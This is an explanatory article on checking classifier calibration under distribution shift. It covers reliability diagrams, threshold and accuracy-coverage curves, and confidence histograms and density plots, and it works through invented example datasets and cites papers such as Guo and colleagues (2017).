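# Accuracy-versus-confidence curves and score distributions: checking a classifier on shifted data

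## What the two plots show

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or e-mails into junk and wanted mail. Most classifiers attach a probability to each class, and users can judge how far to rely on the answer from the probability of the class picked, which is the classifier's confidence. Two plots provide much of the evidence on whether that confidence is reliable. One shows how often the classifier is right at each level of confidence. The other, the score distribution, shows how often each level of confidence occurs. An analyst can draw both plots for data like the training data, and again for other data, to see whether the classifier's confidence still means what it did when its builders tested it.

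### A small network and a large one

The best-known example of the two plots is in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The paper compares two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The classifiers were a five-layer LeNet, a design from 1998, and a 110-layer ResNet, a design then only a year old. For each network, the paper shows a histogram of its confidences above a plot of accuracy against confidence. The LeNet's mean confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the bars of its lower plot ran roughly along the diagonal, where accuracy and confidence are equal. The ResNet was right more often, but its mean confidence was well above its accuracy.

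In the paper's tables, the LeNet misclassified 44.92% of the test images and the ResNet 27.83%, so the larger network was about 17 percentage points more accurate. But its expected calibration error (ECE), which summarizes the lower plot as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.53 points, compared with 4.85 for the LeNet.

A network can get better at answering while getting worse at stating how sure it is. Guo and colleagues observed larger gaps between confidence and accuracy in wider and deeper networks, and in networks trained with little weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they said they had not proved that these factors caused the gaps. They explain that once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, the loss that training minimises can still fall if the network becomes more confident in those correct answers, so training pushes confidence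 up. In one run, test error dropped from 29% to 27% while the same loss, measured on test data, got worse.

The models in that comparison are now old, and its conclusion may not hold for current ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet, a standard dataset with a thousand classes. It found them underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. The more accurate model again had the larger gap between accuracy and confidence, but this time it was underconfident rather than overconfident. When the images were corrupted with noise, blur and similar distortions, accuracy fell faster than confidence. This made the older models more overconfident,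 but it offset some of the newer models' underconfidence and so lowered their ECE. These patterns carried over poorly to four sets of medical images, on which convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new. A model's age and accuracy are therefore a poor guide to whether it is overconfident or underconfident, and the plots have to be redrawn for each model and each kind of data.

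### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

A neural classifier first computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is its confidence. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The softmax function does not ensure that confidence matches accuracy, so the probabilities may be badly wrong as estimates of how often the predictions are correct.

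A classifier is calibrated when they do agree, that is, when for every value p

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. If only 65 are, the classifier is overconfident at that level, and if 90 are, it is underconfident. Since confidences can take almost any value between 0 and 1, no finite sample has enough answers at exactly 0.8 to check this directly. The usual substitute is to group neighbouring confidences into intervals, or bins, and plot the accuracy in each bin against confidence. Most of the literature calls this binned curve a reliability diagram. A calibrated classifier's curve lies on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise.

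The formula above concerns only the class that the classifier picks. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) warn in *Classifier Calibration* that researchers often confuse this property with a much stronger one that covers the whole list of probabilities. Suppose a flower classifier gives 70% to one species of iris, 10% to a second and 20% to a third. The stronger property requires that flowers with that forecast belong to the three species in those proportions. The formula requires only that the classifier's top choice is correct for 70% of all answers given with confidence 0.7, regardless of which species the other 30% belong to. Plots of accuracy against confidence test only the weaker property.

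The probability on the left of the formula depends on which inputs arrive and which labels go with them, although the notation doesn't show this. Calibration is therefore a relation between a classifier and a dataset, and the same classifier, with its weights unchanged, can be calibrated on one dataset and overconfident on another.

### Three ways for data to change

Source data come from the same distribution as the training data, but the classifier did not see them in training. Shifted data come from a different distribution, often for mundane reasons. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) give the example of online services, whose data change with the time of day, the season and what is popular. In their experiments with image classifiers, accuracy and calibration both worsened as they distorted the images more heavily.

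In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a road-sign classifier is trained on pictures taken in dry daylight and then used in rain and at dusk. Dim, streaked pictures are now far more common, but the correct label for a picture of a stop sign is still "stop sign".

In label shift, the class frequencies change while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. For example, flu is rare among a clinic's coughing patients in summer and common in winter, but a patient with flu looks much the same in either season.

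Concept shift is a change in the probability of a label given the same input. For example, a text message about an undelivered parcel was nearly always genuine until fraudsters began sending the same message, after which it was more often fraudulent.

These definitions overlap somewhat. Label shift also changes the probability of a label given the input, because the same cough is more likely to mean flu in January. But in label shift, the new class frequencies explain the entire change, so simple arithmetic can correct for it. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a two-class classifier that was calibrated on equal numbers of positives and negatives, then used where positives are four times as common as negatives. The user should lower the threshold for a positive answer from 0.5 to 0.2, since an input with a probability of 0.2 under the old mix has a probability of 0.5 under the new one. Concept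 shift has no such correction in general, because knowing how many messages are fraudulent isn't enough to work out which wording the fraudsters have copied. Real data often change in more than one of these ways at once, and sometimes in a way that none of the three definitions covers, such as when an input belongs to no class the classifier knows.

Good calibration on source data does not guarantee good calibration on shifted data, even after recalibration, which uses labelled data to adjust a trained classifier's probabilities without retraining it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite image classifiers, tested recalibration on clear images and then measured the effect on cloudy ones. The ECE on the cloudy images was 0.400 before recalibration and 0.403 after.

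### Where the plots come from

Weather forecasters faced the same problem long before neural networks existed. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a 1920 table in which the meteorologist Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and recorded how many fell in each range and how often it rained. In the 40% to 49% range, it rained after 8 of 15 forecasts, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were somewhat too low. The table's columns contain the data for both plots. The number of forecasts in each range gives the score distribution, and the percentage of rain gives the curve. By the 1970s the practice was called reliability, and Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) reported that American forecasters did well by that standard.

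Machine-learning papers generally trace the reliability diagram to the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) describe a forecaster completely by two functions: the relative frequency of each forecast, and the relative frequency of rain after that forecast. They also explain why the second function is not enough. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days and announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless. Only the first function reveals this, because it shows that all the forecasts are the same. Among calibrated forecasters, those whose forecasts spread further towards 0 and 1 are, roughly speaking, more informative.

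*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) used both plots to compare ten machine-learning methods on eight two-class problems, with a histogram above each reliability diagram. The plots show the probability of one fixed class, not the confidence of the predicted class, so the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and a confident "no" appears at the far left. The small neural networks of the time followed the diagonal closely, so the overconfident ResNet came as a surprise twelve years later.

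### Four sets of invented figures

A small example with invented figures shows exactly what information each plot provides. One classifier answers four sets of 1,000 examples each: one of source data (Source) and three of shifted data (Sets A, B and C). Its confidence takes only the values 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, so no bins are needed. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) notes that drawing the curve is straightforward when only a few values occur. Each cell gives the number of correct answers out of the number of examples at that confidence.

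| Confidence | Source | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 22 of 40 | 110 of 200 | 20 of 40 | 100 of 200 |
| 0.65 | 65 of 100 | 130 of 200 | 55 of 100 | 110 of 200 |
| 0.75 | 120 of 160 | 150 of 200 | 96 of 160 | 120 of 200 |
| 0.85 | 170 of 200 | 170 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| 0.95 | 475 of 500 | 190 of 200 | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.711 | 0.630 |
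| Mean confidence | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.852 | 0.750 |

Dividing within each cell gives two distinct curves. On Source and Set A, accuracy equals confidence at each level, so their curve lies on the diagonal. On Sets B and C, the accuracies are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, all below the diagonal. There are also two distinct score distributions. Source and Set B have half of their examples at 0.95, while Sets A and C have a fifth of their examples at each confidence value.

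Overall accuracy is the average of the curve, with the score distribution supplying the weights:

overall accuracy = sum over p of (share of examples with confidence p) × (accuracy at confidence p).

For Source this comes to 0.04 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.852. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any classifier, calibrated or not, and for bins as well as single values. Accuracy can therefore fall because the classifier is right less often at a given confidence, or because more of its predictions have confidences at which it is less accurate. Each plot shows only one of these changes.

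Accuracy has dropped by ten points on Set A, but the classifier's confidence is still reliable. Answers with confidence 0.95 are right 95% of the time, as before, though there are fewer of them. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure might wrongly stop trusting the confidence. The curve alone wouldn't reveal the drop, since it is identical to Source's.

Set B is the more dangerous case. Its histogram matches Source's exactly, so anyone who monitors only the confidences won't notice a problem. A user who accepts answers at 0.95 confidence expects one error in twenty but gets one in five.

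In Set C both the score distribution and the curve have changed, and accuracy is down by 0.222. How much of the drop is due to each depends on which change is applied first. If the score distribution is changed first, it accounts for 0.102 of the drop and the curve for the other 0.120. If the curve is changed first, it accounts for 0.141 and the distribution for 0.081. The order matters because the new curve falls furthest below the old one at confidences of 0.75 and above, where Source has 86% of its examples and Set C only 60%.

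## Drawing accuracy against confidence

Researchers use the phrase "accuracy versus confidence" for two different plots. In the binned curve, each point gives the accuracy of the answers whose confidence lies in a narrow interval, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In the threshold curve, each point gives the accuracy of all the answers whose confidence is at least some value, such as 0.8. Both plots have confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, and both usually rise from left to right, so they are easy to confuse. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) mentions that some writers keep "reliability diagram" for a bar chart and call the line version a "reliability plot", but both of those are binned curves, so these names don't distinguish binned from threshold curves.

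### The binned curve

To draw a binned curve, an analyst needs two facts about each labelled example: the classifier's confidence and whether its answer was right. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals of equal width and sort the examples into them. For each bin B they then compute two averages:

acc(B) = correct answers in B / all answers in B

conf(B) = sum of the confidences in B / all answers in B.

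The bin's point goes at conf(B) on the horizontal axis and acc(B) on the vertical axis, so points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it underconfidence.

Some analysts plot the point at the middle of the interval instead, which can be misleading when the confidences cluster near one end. Suppose nearly all the confidences between 0.9 and 1 are close to 0.99, and 99% of those answers are right. The classifier is calibrated there, but a point plotted at 0.95 would sit 0.04 above the diagonal and make the classifier look underconfident.

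Some bins may be empty. The largest of K probabilities can't be smaller than 1/K, so a two-class classifier never has a confidence below 0.5 and the left half of its plot stays blank. Analysts should leave out empty bins, since they have no accuracy to plot. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains. A point based on 5 answers looks the same as one based on 5,000, which is one reason to draw a histogram beside the diagram.

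### The threshold curve

The threshold curve suits a system that acts only on its more confident answers. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, had in mind a user who sets a minimum confidence and passes everything below it to a person or a simpler model. For each threshold t they plot

accuracy at t = correct answers with confidence ≥ t / all answers with confidence ≥ t.

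A user who needs 95% accuracy finds where the curve reaches 0.95 and reads the threshold off the horizontal axis.

The diagonal is the wrong reference for this curve. The answers above a threshold of 0.8 include some with confidence 0.85 and some with 0.95, so a calibrated classifier should be right on more than 80% of them. Averaging the definition of calibration over all the answers above the threshold gives the correct reference:

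accuracy at t = mean confidence of the answers with confidence ≥ t.

That mean is never less than t, so a calibrated classifier's threshold curve lies on or above the diagonal. Its distance above the diagonal depends on how the confidence scores are distributed between t and 1.

In the four invented sets, the threshold curves pass through these values:

| Threshold | Source | Set A | Set B | Set C |
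|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.711 | 0.630 |
| 0.6 | 0.865 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.663 |
| 0.7 | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| 0.8 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 0.771 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Source and Set A have identical binned curves, and the classifier is calibrated on both. But Set A's threshold curve is lower at every threshold except the last, where only the answers with confidence 0.95 remain. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, 500 of the 860 remaining Source answers have confidence 0.95, compared with 200 of the 600 in Set A. A threshold curve can therefore drop on shifted data because a smaller share of the answers have high confidence, so the drop alone is not evidence that confidence has become less reliable.

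Set B can lead to the opposite mistake. The classifier is overconfident on it at every level, but its threshold curve is above the diagonal at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so someone comparing the two would see nothing wrong until 0.8. The right comparison is with the mean confidence above each threshold. Set B has the same score distribution as Source, so its mean confidence equals the value in the Source column. Set B's accuracy is between 0.141 and 0.150 below that value at every threshold. The analyst should draw the mean-confidence line separately for each dataset, because it depends on the score distribution.

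Even then, a match at one threshold is weak evidence of calibration, because overconfidence at 0.95 can cancel underconfidence at 0.75. A match at every threshold is much stronger evidence. Subtracting the totals at one threshold from those at the threshold below leaves the totals for answers with confidence between the two, so if the two lines coincide everywhere, accuracy equals confidence at each level.

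Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expect the curve to rise steadily, since answers with at least 90% confidence should be more accurate than those with at least 80%. This holds if the classifier is calibrated, but may fail otherwise. Raising the threshold to exclude a group of answers improves accuracy only if that group is less accurate than the answers that remain. If a classifier makes many of its mistakes at very high confidence, the curve falls towards the right, meaning that stricter thresholds leave less accurate answers.

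### Choosing the bins

The threshold curve needs no bins, but a binned curve can look quite different when the analyst changes the bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams differed drastically, and one had a sharp upward spike.

Equal-width bins are easy to read and have the same edges on every dataset, which helps when comparing source data with shifted data. But the number of examples per bin can vary widely. On Source, with bins of width 0.1, the lowest bin holds 40 examples and the highest holds 500.

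The usual alternative is to give every bin the same number of examples. This evens out the noise, but the edges then depend on the data, so corresponding bins on the source and shifted data may cover different ranges of confidence. Tied confidences also cause a problem, which Dimitriadis and colleagues identify as the typical reason equal-count bins remain unstable. Suppose an analyst divides Source into five bins of 200. The lowest bin takes all 40 examples at 0.55, all 100 at 0.65 and 60 of the 160 at 0.75. Which 60 it takes depends on the order of the file. Of those 160 answers, 120 are right, so the bin could get anywhere from 20 to 60 right answers from that group. Its accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0.535 to 0.735, while its mean confidence is 0.66 in every case. A random order would usually give an accuracy near 0.66, but a file sorted by class or date is not in random order.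 Keeping tied examples together avoids the problem but makes the bins slightly unequal.

With few bins, each point averages over a wide range of confidences and can hide a bend in the curve, but adding bins leaves fewer examples for each point. For equal-count bins, Dimitriadis and colleagues show that with n examples in m bins, the variance of a point is proportional to m/n and its squared bias to 1/m². The total error therefore shrinks fastest if m grows with the cube root of n, so that the number of bins doubles when the number of examples grows eightfold. If the number of bins stays fixed, at ten for example, some bias remains however much data is added.

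### Separating a gap from noise

The accuracy in a bin is an estimate from a limited number of answers. If the true accuracy is p and the bin holds n independent answers, the estimate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/40) = 0.079 for the 40 Source examples at confidence 0.55, and 0.010 for the 500 at 0.95. Error bars of two standard errors therefore extend about 0.16 above and below the curve at its left end and 0.02 at its right end.

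These numbers affect how much of Set B's curve an analyst can trust. At a confidence of 0.55, accuracy is 0.50. That gap of 0.05 is well under one standard error, so a calibrated classifier could easily have produced it. The gap is about two standard errors at 0.65, and at 0.95 it is 0.15, or about 15 standard errors. The evidence of overconfidence on Set B therefore comes almost entirely from the more confident answers.

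The formula is unreliable for small bins where every answer is right. The observed accuracy is then 1, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, even for a bin of three answers. The formula also assumes independent answers. Twenty frames from one video, or ten scans of one patient, carry less information than the same number of unrelated images, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

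Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, estimated how far from the diagonal the points would fall by chance if the forecasts were perfectly reliable. Applied to a classifier, their method draws a new sample from the observed confidences and marks each answer as right with a probability equal to its confidence. It then bins the simulated answers and records the accuracy in each bin. After many repetitions, the middle 90% (say) of the simulated accuracies in each bin forms that bin's consistency bar. The method works with any choice of bins. Even a bin in which every real answer was right gets a sensible bar, because the simulation uses the confidences and not the observed accuracy.

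For 40 answers at a confidence of 0.55, the 90% consistency bar runs from about 17 right answers to 27, or from 0.43 to 0.68. Set B has 20 right answers, which is inside the bar. For 500 answers at a confidence of 0.95, the bar runs from roughly 0.93 to 0.97, and Set B's accuracy of 0.80 is far below it.

Consistency bars are drawn around the diagonal to test whether calibration is plausible, while confidence bars are drawn around the observed points to give a range for the true accuracy. Confidence bars are often more useful for shifted data, because an analyst who already suspects that calibration has failed wants to know by how much. Both kinds usually apply to one point at a time, so with five independent points and 90% consistency bars, there is about a 40% chance that at least one point falls outside its bar even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

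A threshold curve needs error bars too. Its neighbouring points share most of their examples, so it looks smooth even when it is based on little data, and a chance run of errors at high confidence lowers many points at once. For example, the 475 right answers at 0.95 count towards every point on Source's threshold curve.

### A curve without chosen bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues developed CORP, a method that doesn't require the analyst to choose bins. They designed it for forecasts of a yes-or-no event, which here is whether the classifier's answer is right. CORP assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises and finds the curve that best fits the data under that assumption, a technique called isotonic regression.

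The algorithm sorts the examples by confidence and groups those with the same value. Wherever a group has higher accuracy than the next group up, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their combined accuracy. It repeats this until no group is more accurate than the one above it. On all four invented sets, accuracy already rises at every step, so nothing merges and CORP reproduces the original five points. If only 45 of Set B's 100 answers at 0.65 confidence had been right, their accuracy would have been 0.45, below the 0.50 accuracy of the group at 0.55 confidence. CORP would then have pooled the two groups into a flat stretch at 65/140, or 0.46. Each flat stretch is in effect a bin whose edges the data determine.

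In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than every binning scheme they tested, at every sample size. Those simulations used calibrated forecasts, whose true curve is the diagonal, so CORP's central assumption held by design. In further simulations based on real datasets, CORP mostly kept its advantage, but binning with very few bins was slightly more accurate when the true curve was nearly flat.

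On shifted data, the assumption can fail. A classifier may be wrong more often at a confidence of 0.99 than at 0.8, for example when it confuses objects of a kind it never saw in training with a familiar class. CORP cannot draw a falling curve. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains that violations of the assumption appear as horizontal segments. A flat stretch at the right end might therefore mean that accuracy stays level as confidence rises, or that it falls. An analyst who suspects a fall should also draw an ordinary binned curve, with error bars, to tell the two apart.

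### Accuracy against coverage

The threshold curve shows how accurate the accepted answers are, but not how many there are. A threshold of 0.9 accepts 50% of Source but only 20% of Set A, with an accuracy of 0.95 on both. The share of examples at or above the threshold is the coverage, and many papers put it on the horizontal axis in place of the threshold. Others plot the error rate among accepted answers, called the risk, against coverage. Risk is one minus accuracy, so this risk-coverage curve is the accuracy-coverage curve flipped vertically.

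On Source, accuracy is 0.852 at full coverage, 0.865 at 96%, 0.890 at 86%, 0.921 at 70% and 0.950 at 50%. To compare datasets or models at the same coverage, an analyst may have to split a group of answers with tied confidences. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected error rate under a random order within the group, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the file. At 50% coverage on Set A, the classifier accepts all 400 answers with confidence 0.85 or 0.95, of which 360 are right, and 100 of the 200 with confidence 0.75, of which 75 are expected to be right. The accuracy is therefore 435/500, or 0.87, compared with 0.95 on Source, 0.80 on Set B and 0.72 on Set C.

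An accuracy-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidences, because lowering the threshold admits examples from the most confident to the least. If Source's five confidence values were replaced with 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, the classifier would become badly overconfident, and its binned curve would drop far below the diagonal. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier would accept every example, with an accuracy of 0.852 instead of 0.950, but its accuracy-coverage curve would not change. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) makes the general point that any strictly increasing transformation of confidence preserves this curve but may change calibration.

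This makes coverage the fairer basis for comparing two models. In the example, the distorted classifier would look worse at 0.9 on a threshold curve, although a user could get the original results by raising the threshold to 0.98. Comparing models at equal coverage shows how well each does when both have to answer the same share of the examples.

The same property means the curve contains no information about calibration. The binned curve shows whether predictions made with 0.9 confidence are still correct 90% of the time. Good calibration also doesn't ensure a useful ranking. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but identical forecasts can't be ranked.

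Recalibration therefore tends to do little for the accuracy-coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that temperature scaling, a common method that divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number, improved calibration but not ranking. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the ranking of answers somewhat, because each answer's new confidence depends on the scores for all classes. For example, one answer might have class probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Dividing the scores by 0.5 changes the top probabilities to about 0.51 and 0.63, so the second answer now ranks above the first.

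Rabanser and Papernot also describe the best possible curve for a classifier with overall accuracy a. If confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, accuracy would stay at 1 until coverage reached a and would then fall as a/c, where c is the coverage. On Source, a is 0.852, so a perfect ranking would give an accuracy of 1 at 70% coverage, compared with the actual 0.921. Part of such a gap may be impossible to close, because some inputs are ambiguous and no confidence score could predict which of two equally blurred images the classifier will get right.

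An accuracy-coverage curve reflects both how accurate a classifier is and how well its confidence ranks its answers. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that this is an advantage. Other common measures score only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A less accurate classifier can do better on such a measure if its additional mistakes are easy to spot, though its users would be worse off. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the average error rate over all coverages as the main score. In their large comparison across many kinds of shift, the plain top-class probability did best overall, ahead of more elaborate confidence scores. For comparing confidence scores rather than classifiers, *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) advises keeping the classifier fixed.

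A deployed system, however, usually has a fixed threshold rather than a fixed coverage. Suppose its builders chose 0.8 because it gave an accuracy of 0.921 at 70% coverage on Source. On Set A, the same threshold gives an accuracy of 0.90 but accepts only 40% of the examples, so people must handle twice as many cases as on Source. On Set B, it still accepts 70%, but accuracy drops to 0.771.

### Digits mixed with letters

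Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the threshold curve to test classifiers on inputs from outside their training classes. They trained small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, then tested them on a mix of MNIST digits and NotMNIST images, which are the same size but show letters. The networks could output only digits, so every prediction on a letter was wrong and should have had low confidence.

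The paper compares two ways of producing the probabilities. MC-dropout runs one network several times, randomly switching off some of its units on each run, and averages the results. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, each trained from different random starting weights. On the mixed images, MC-dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, because it assigned high confidence to digit labels for some of the letters. The ensembles did much better but still made some of these errors. The networks in an ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

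The height of these curves depends heavily on how many letters are in the mixture, a number Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do not state. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of digits right. On 10,000 digits and 10,000 letters, it gets 9,800 of 20,000 images right, so its curve starts at 0.49. With only 1,000 letters, the curve starts at 0.89. The effect persists at higher thresholds. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9 the classifier accepts a fifth of the letters and 9,500 of the digits, and gets 99% of those digits right. Its accuracy there is 0.82 with 10,000 letters and 0.97 with 1,000, although it treats each image the same way in both tests.

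Threshold curves from two papers are therefore comparable only if the mixtures are the same. Within one experiment, all methods classify the same images, so the comparison between ensembles and MC-dropout is valid for a user who applies the same threshold to both. But it doesn't show why MC-dropout did worse. Its confidences may have been too high on all images, and a stricter threshold would then have helped. Or it may have ranked letters above digits in confidence, and then no threshold would have helped much. An accuracy-coverage curve for the same predictions would distinguish these explanations. With equal numbers of digits and letters, even a perfect ranking would keep accuracy at 1 only up to a coverage of 0.49.

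The classifier also cannot be exactly calibrated on the letters alone. Its accuracy on them is 0 because they belong to none of its ten classes, but with ten classes its confidence is always at least 0.1. Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving misclassified images of known classes out of tests with unknown classes, so that the result measures only how well confidence separates correctly classified known images from unknown ones. A user who will meet both kinds of error learns more from a test that includes all the images, with the mixing ratio stated and the confidences for known and unknown classes plotted separately.

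## Drawing the distribution of predicted probabilities

Guo and colleagues printed a histogram of confidences above each reliability diagram, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that most later papers left the histogram out. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) calls this omission a common pitfall, because perfect calibration at some level of confidence matters little if the classifier rarely gives that confidence.

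### Which probability to plot

The distribution usually plotted is that of confidence, the top-class probability, because it has the same horizontal axis as the accuracy curve. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that some classifiers output only this probability. But a plot of confidence doesn't show which classes the classifier predicted.

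In a two-class task, analysts often plot the predicted probability of the positive class. Suppose a spam filter receives 1,000 e-mails a day and gives each one a spam probability of either 0.1 or 0.9. On Monday it gives 0.9 to 100 e-mails, and on Tuesday it gives 0.9 to 400. A histogram of the spam probability shows this change, but a histogram of confidence shows 1,000 e-mails at 0.9 on both days, because the predicted class has probability 0.9 whether the prediction is spam or not spam.

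With labeled data, an analyst can plot the distribution of the predicted positive-class probability separately for actual positives and actual negatives. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) uses such plots to show what a ROC curve leaves out. A ROC curve plots the share of positives that a classifier catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, for every threshold. Like the accuracy-coverage curve, it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a diagnostic model gives most healthy patients about 0.2 and most sick patients about 0.7, and the threshold is set at 0.5. If every score is half as large at another hospital, the ROC curve stays the same, but the sick patients now score about 0.35 and the model misses nearly all of them. Histograms from the two hospitals would show the drop in scores.

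Plotting the probability of the true class also requires labels. This is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so it equals the confidence when the answer is right. A classifier might give two wrong answers with confidence 0.55, but assign the correct label 0.44 in one case and 0.01 in the other. Log loss, which most neural classifiers minimise in training, is minus the logarithm of this probability, so it is 0.82 for the first answer and 4.61 for the second. A plot of true-class probability therefore shows which examples dominate the loss. With three or more classes, it doesn't show the exact accuracy, because an answer with a true-class probability of 0.4 may be right or wrong.

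Entropy summarizes the whole prediction in one number:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K).

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable. Using natural logarithms, the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.74, while 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.04. Both predictions have a confidence of 0.50, but in the first, one class is nearly ruled out. With only two classes, confidence determines entropy, so an entropy plot adds no information. When tasks have different numbers of classes, dividing by log K puts their entropies on a common scale from 0 to 1.

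Entropy and confidence can be computed without labels, so both are available even for inputs that belong to no known class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues drew entropy histograms for ensembles and MC-dropout networks trained on digits. Both methods had low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensembles' entropy rose as they added networks, and it rose much faster than that of MC-dropout, whose histogram kept a peak near zero. That peak consists of confident wrong answers, because entropy near zero means that almost all the probability is on one digit.

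### Histograms, density plots and cumulative plots

A histogram counts the examples in each interval of probability, or bin. Wide bins merge separate peaks, while very narrow ones make random variation look like peaks. *Visualizing distributions of data*, from the guide to the Python plotting library seaborn, advises checking that any pattern persists across several bin widths. The four invented sets have only five confidence values, so one bar per value shows their distributions exactly.

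A kernel density plot replaces the bars with a smooth curve. The program places a small bump, usually a Gaussian bell curve, at each example's confidence and averages the bumps. For n examples with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the height of the curve at x is

f(x) = (1/nh) × sum over i of K((x − cᵢ)/h),

where K is the standard bell curve and h is the bandwidth, which sets the width of each bump. The total area is 1, but the height can be well above 1. On Source, a bandwidth of 0.05 gives a height of 4.2 at a confidence of 0.95. It also gives 3.4 at 0.90, where Source has no examples at all, because the bumps at 0.85 and 0.95 overlap there. A density plot always looks smooth, even when the data consist of a few repeated values, as they often do when language models state their confidence in round numbers.

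Choosing a bandwidth is like choosing a bin width. Wider bins or kernels reduce noise but blur detail, as Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) describe for reliability diagrams in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*. Chidambaram and Ge used a bandwidth of 0.05, reasoning that a good guide is one divided by the usual number of bins (15 to 20). Some methods use wider kernels where examples are scarce, which Lane says can work better there than a fixed width.

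A cumulative plot shows, at each confidence, the share of examples with that confidence or less. It needs neither bins nor a bandwidth. Source's curve rises through 0.04, 0.14, 0.30 and 0.50 to 1.00, and Set A's rises through 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 to 1.00. The largest vertical distance between them is 0.30, so the share of answers with a confidence of 0.75 or less is 30 percentage points higher in Set A than in Source. Some statistical tests for unlabelled data use this distance. However, peaks appear only as steep stretches of the curve, which most readers find harder to spot than a tall bar.

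### The edges at 0 and 1

Density plots are least reliable near 0 and 1, where many classifiers put most of their predictions. A Gaussian bump extends without limit in both directions, but a probability can't exceed 1. A bump of width 0.05 centred on 0.98 has 34% of its area above 1, and a bump centred on 1 has half.

The lost area makes the curve too low near the edge. If confidences were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the curve at 1 would be only half as high as it should be. A reader might conclude that the classifier rarely gives confidences close to 1. Cutting the curve off at 1 removes the impossible values but, as seaborn's guide warns, leaves the rest too low. Cutting off both datasets' curves would also distort the comparison between them, because at this bandwidth 8% of Source's area lies above 1, compared with 3% of Set A's.

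A common remedy is reflection, which folds the area beyond the edge back inside. For a confidence of 0.98, the program adds a mirror-image bump at 1.02 and keeps only the part below 1. Reflection restores the missing area, but it makes the curve level at the edge, so a distribution that climbs steeply towards 1 looks flatter there than it is. It can also move a peak. On Source, the reflected curve peaks near 0.98, although no example has a confidence above 0.95. A plot of top-class probability for a two-class task also needs reflection at 0.5, since confidence can't be lower than that.

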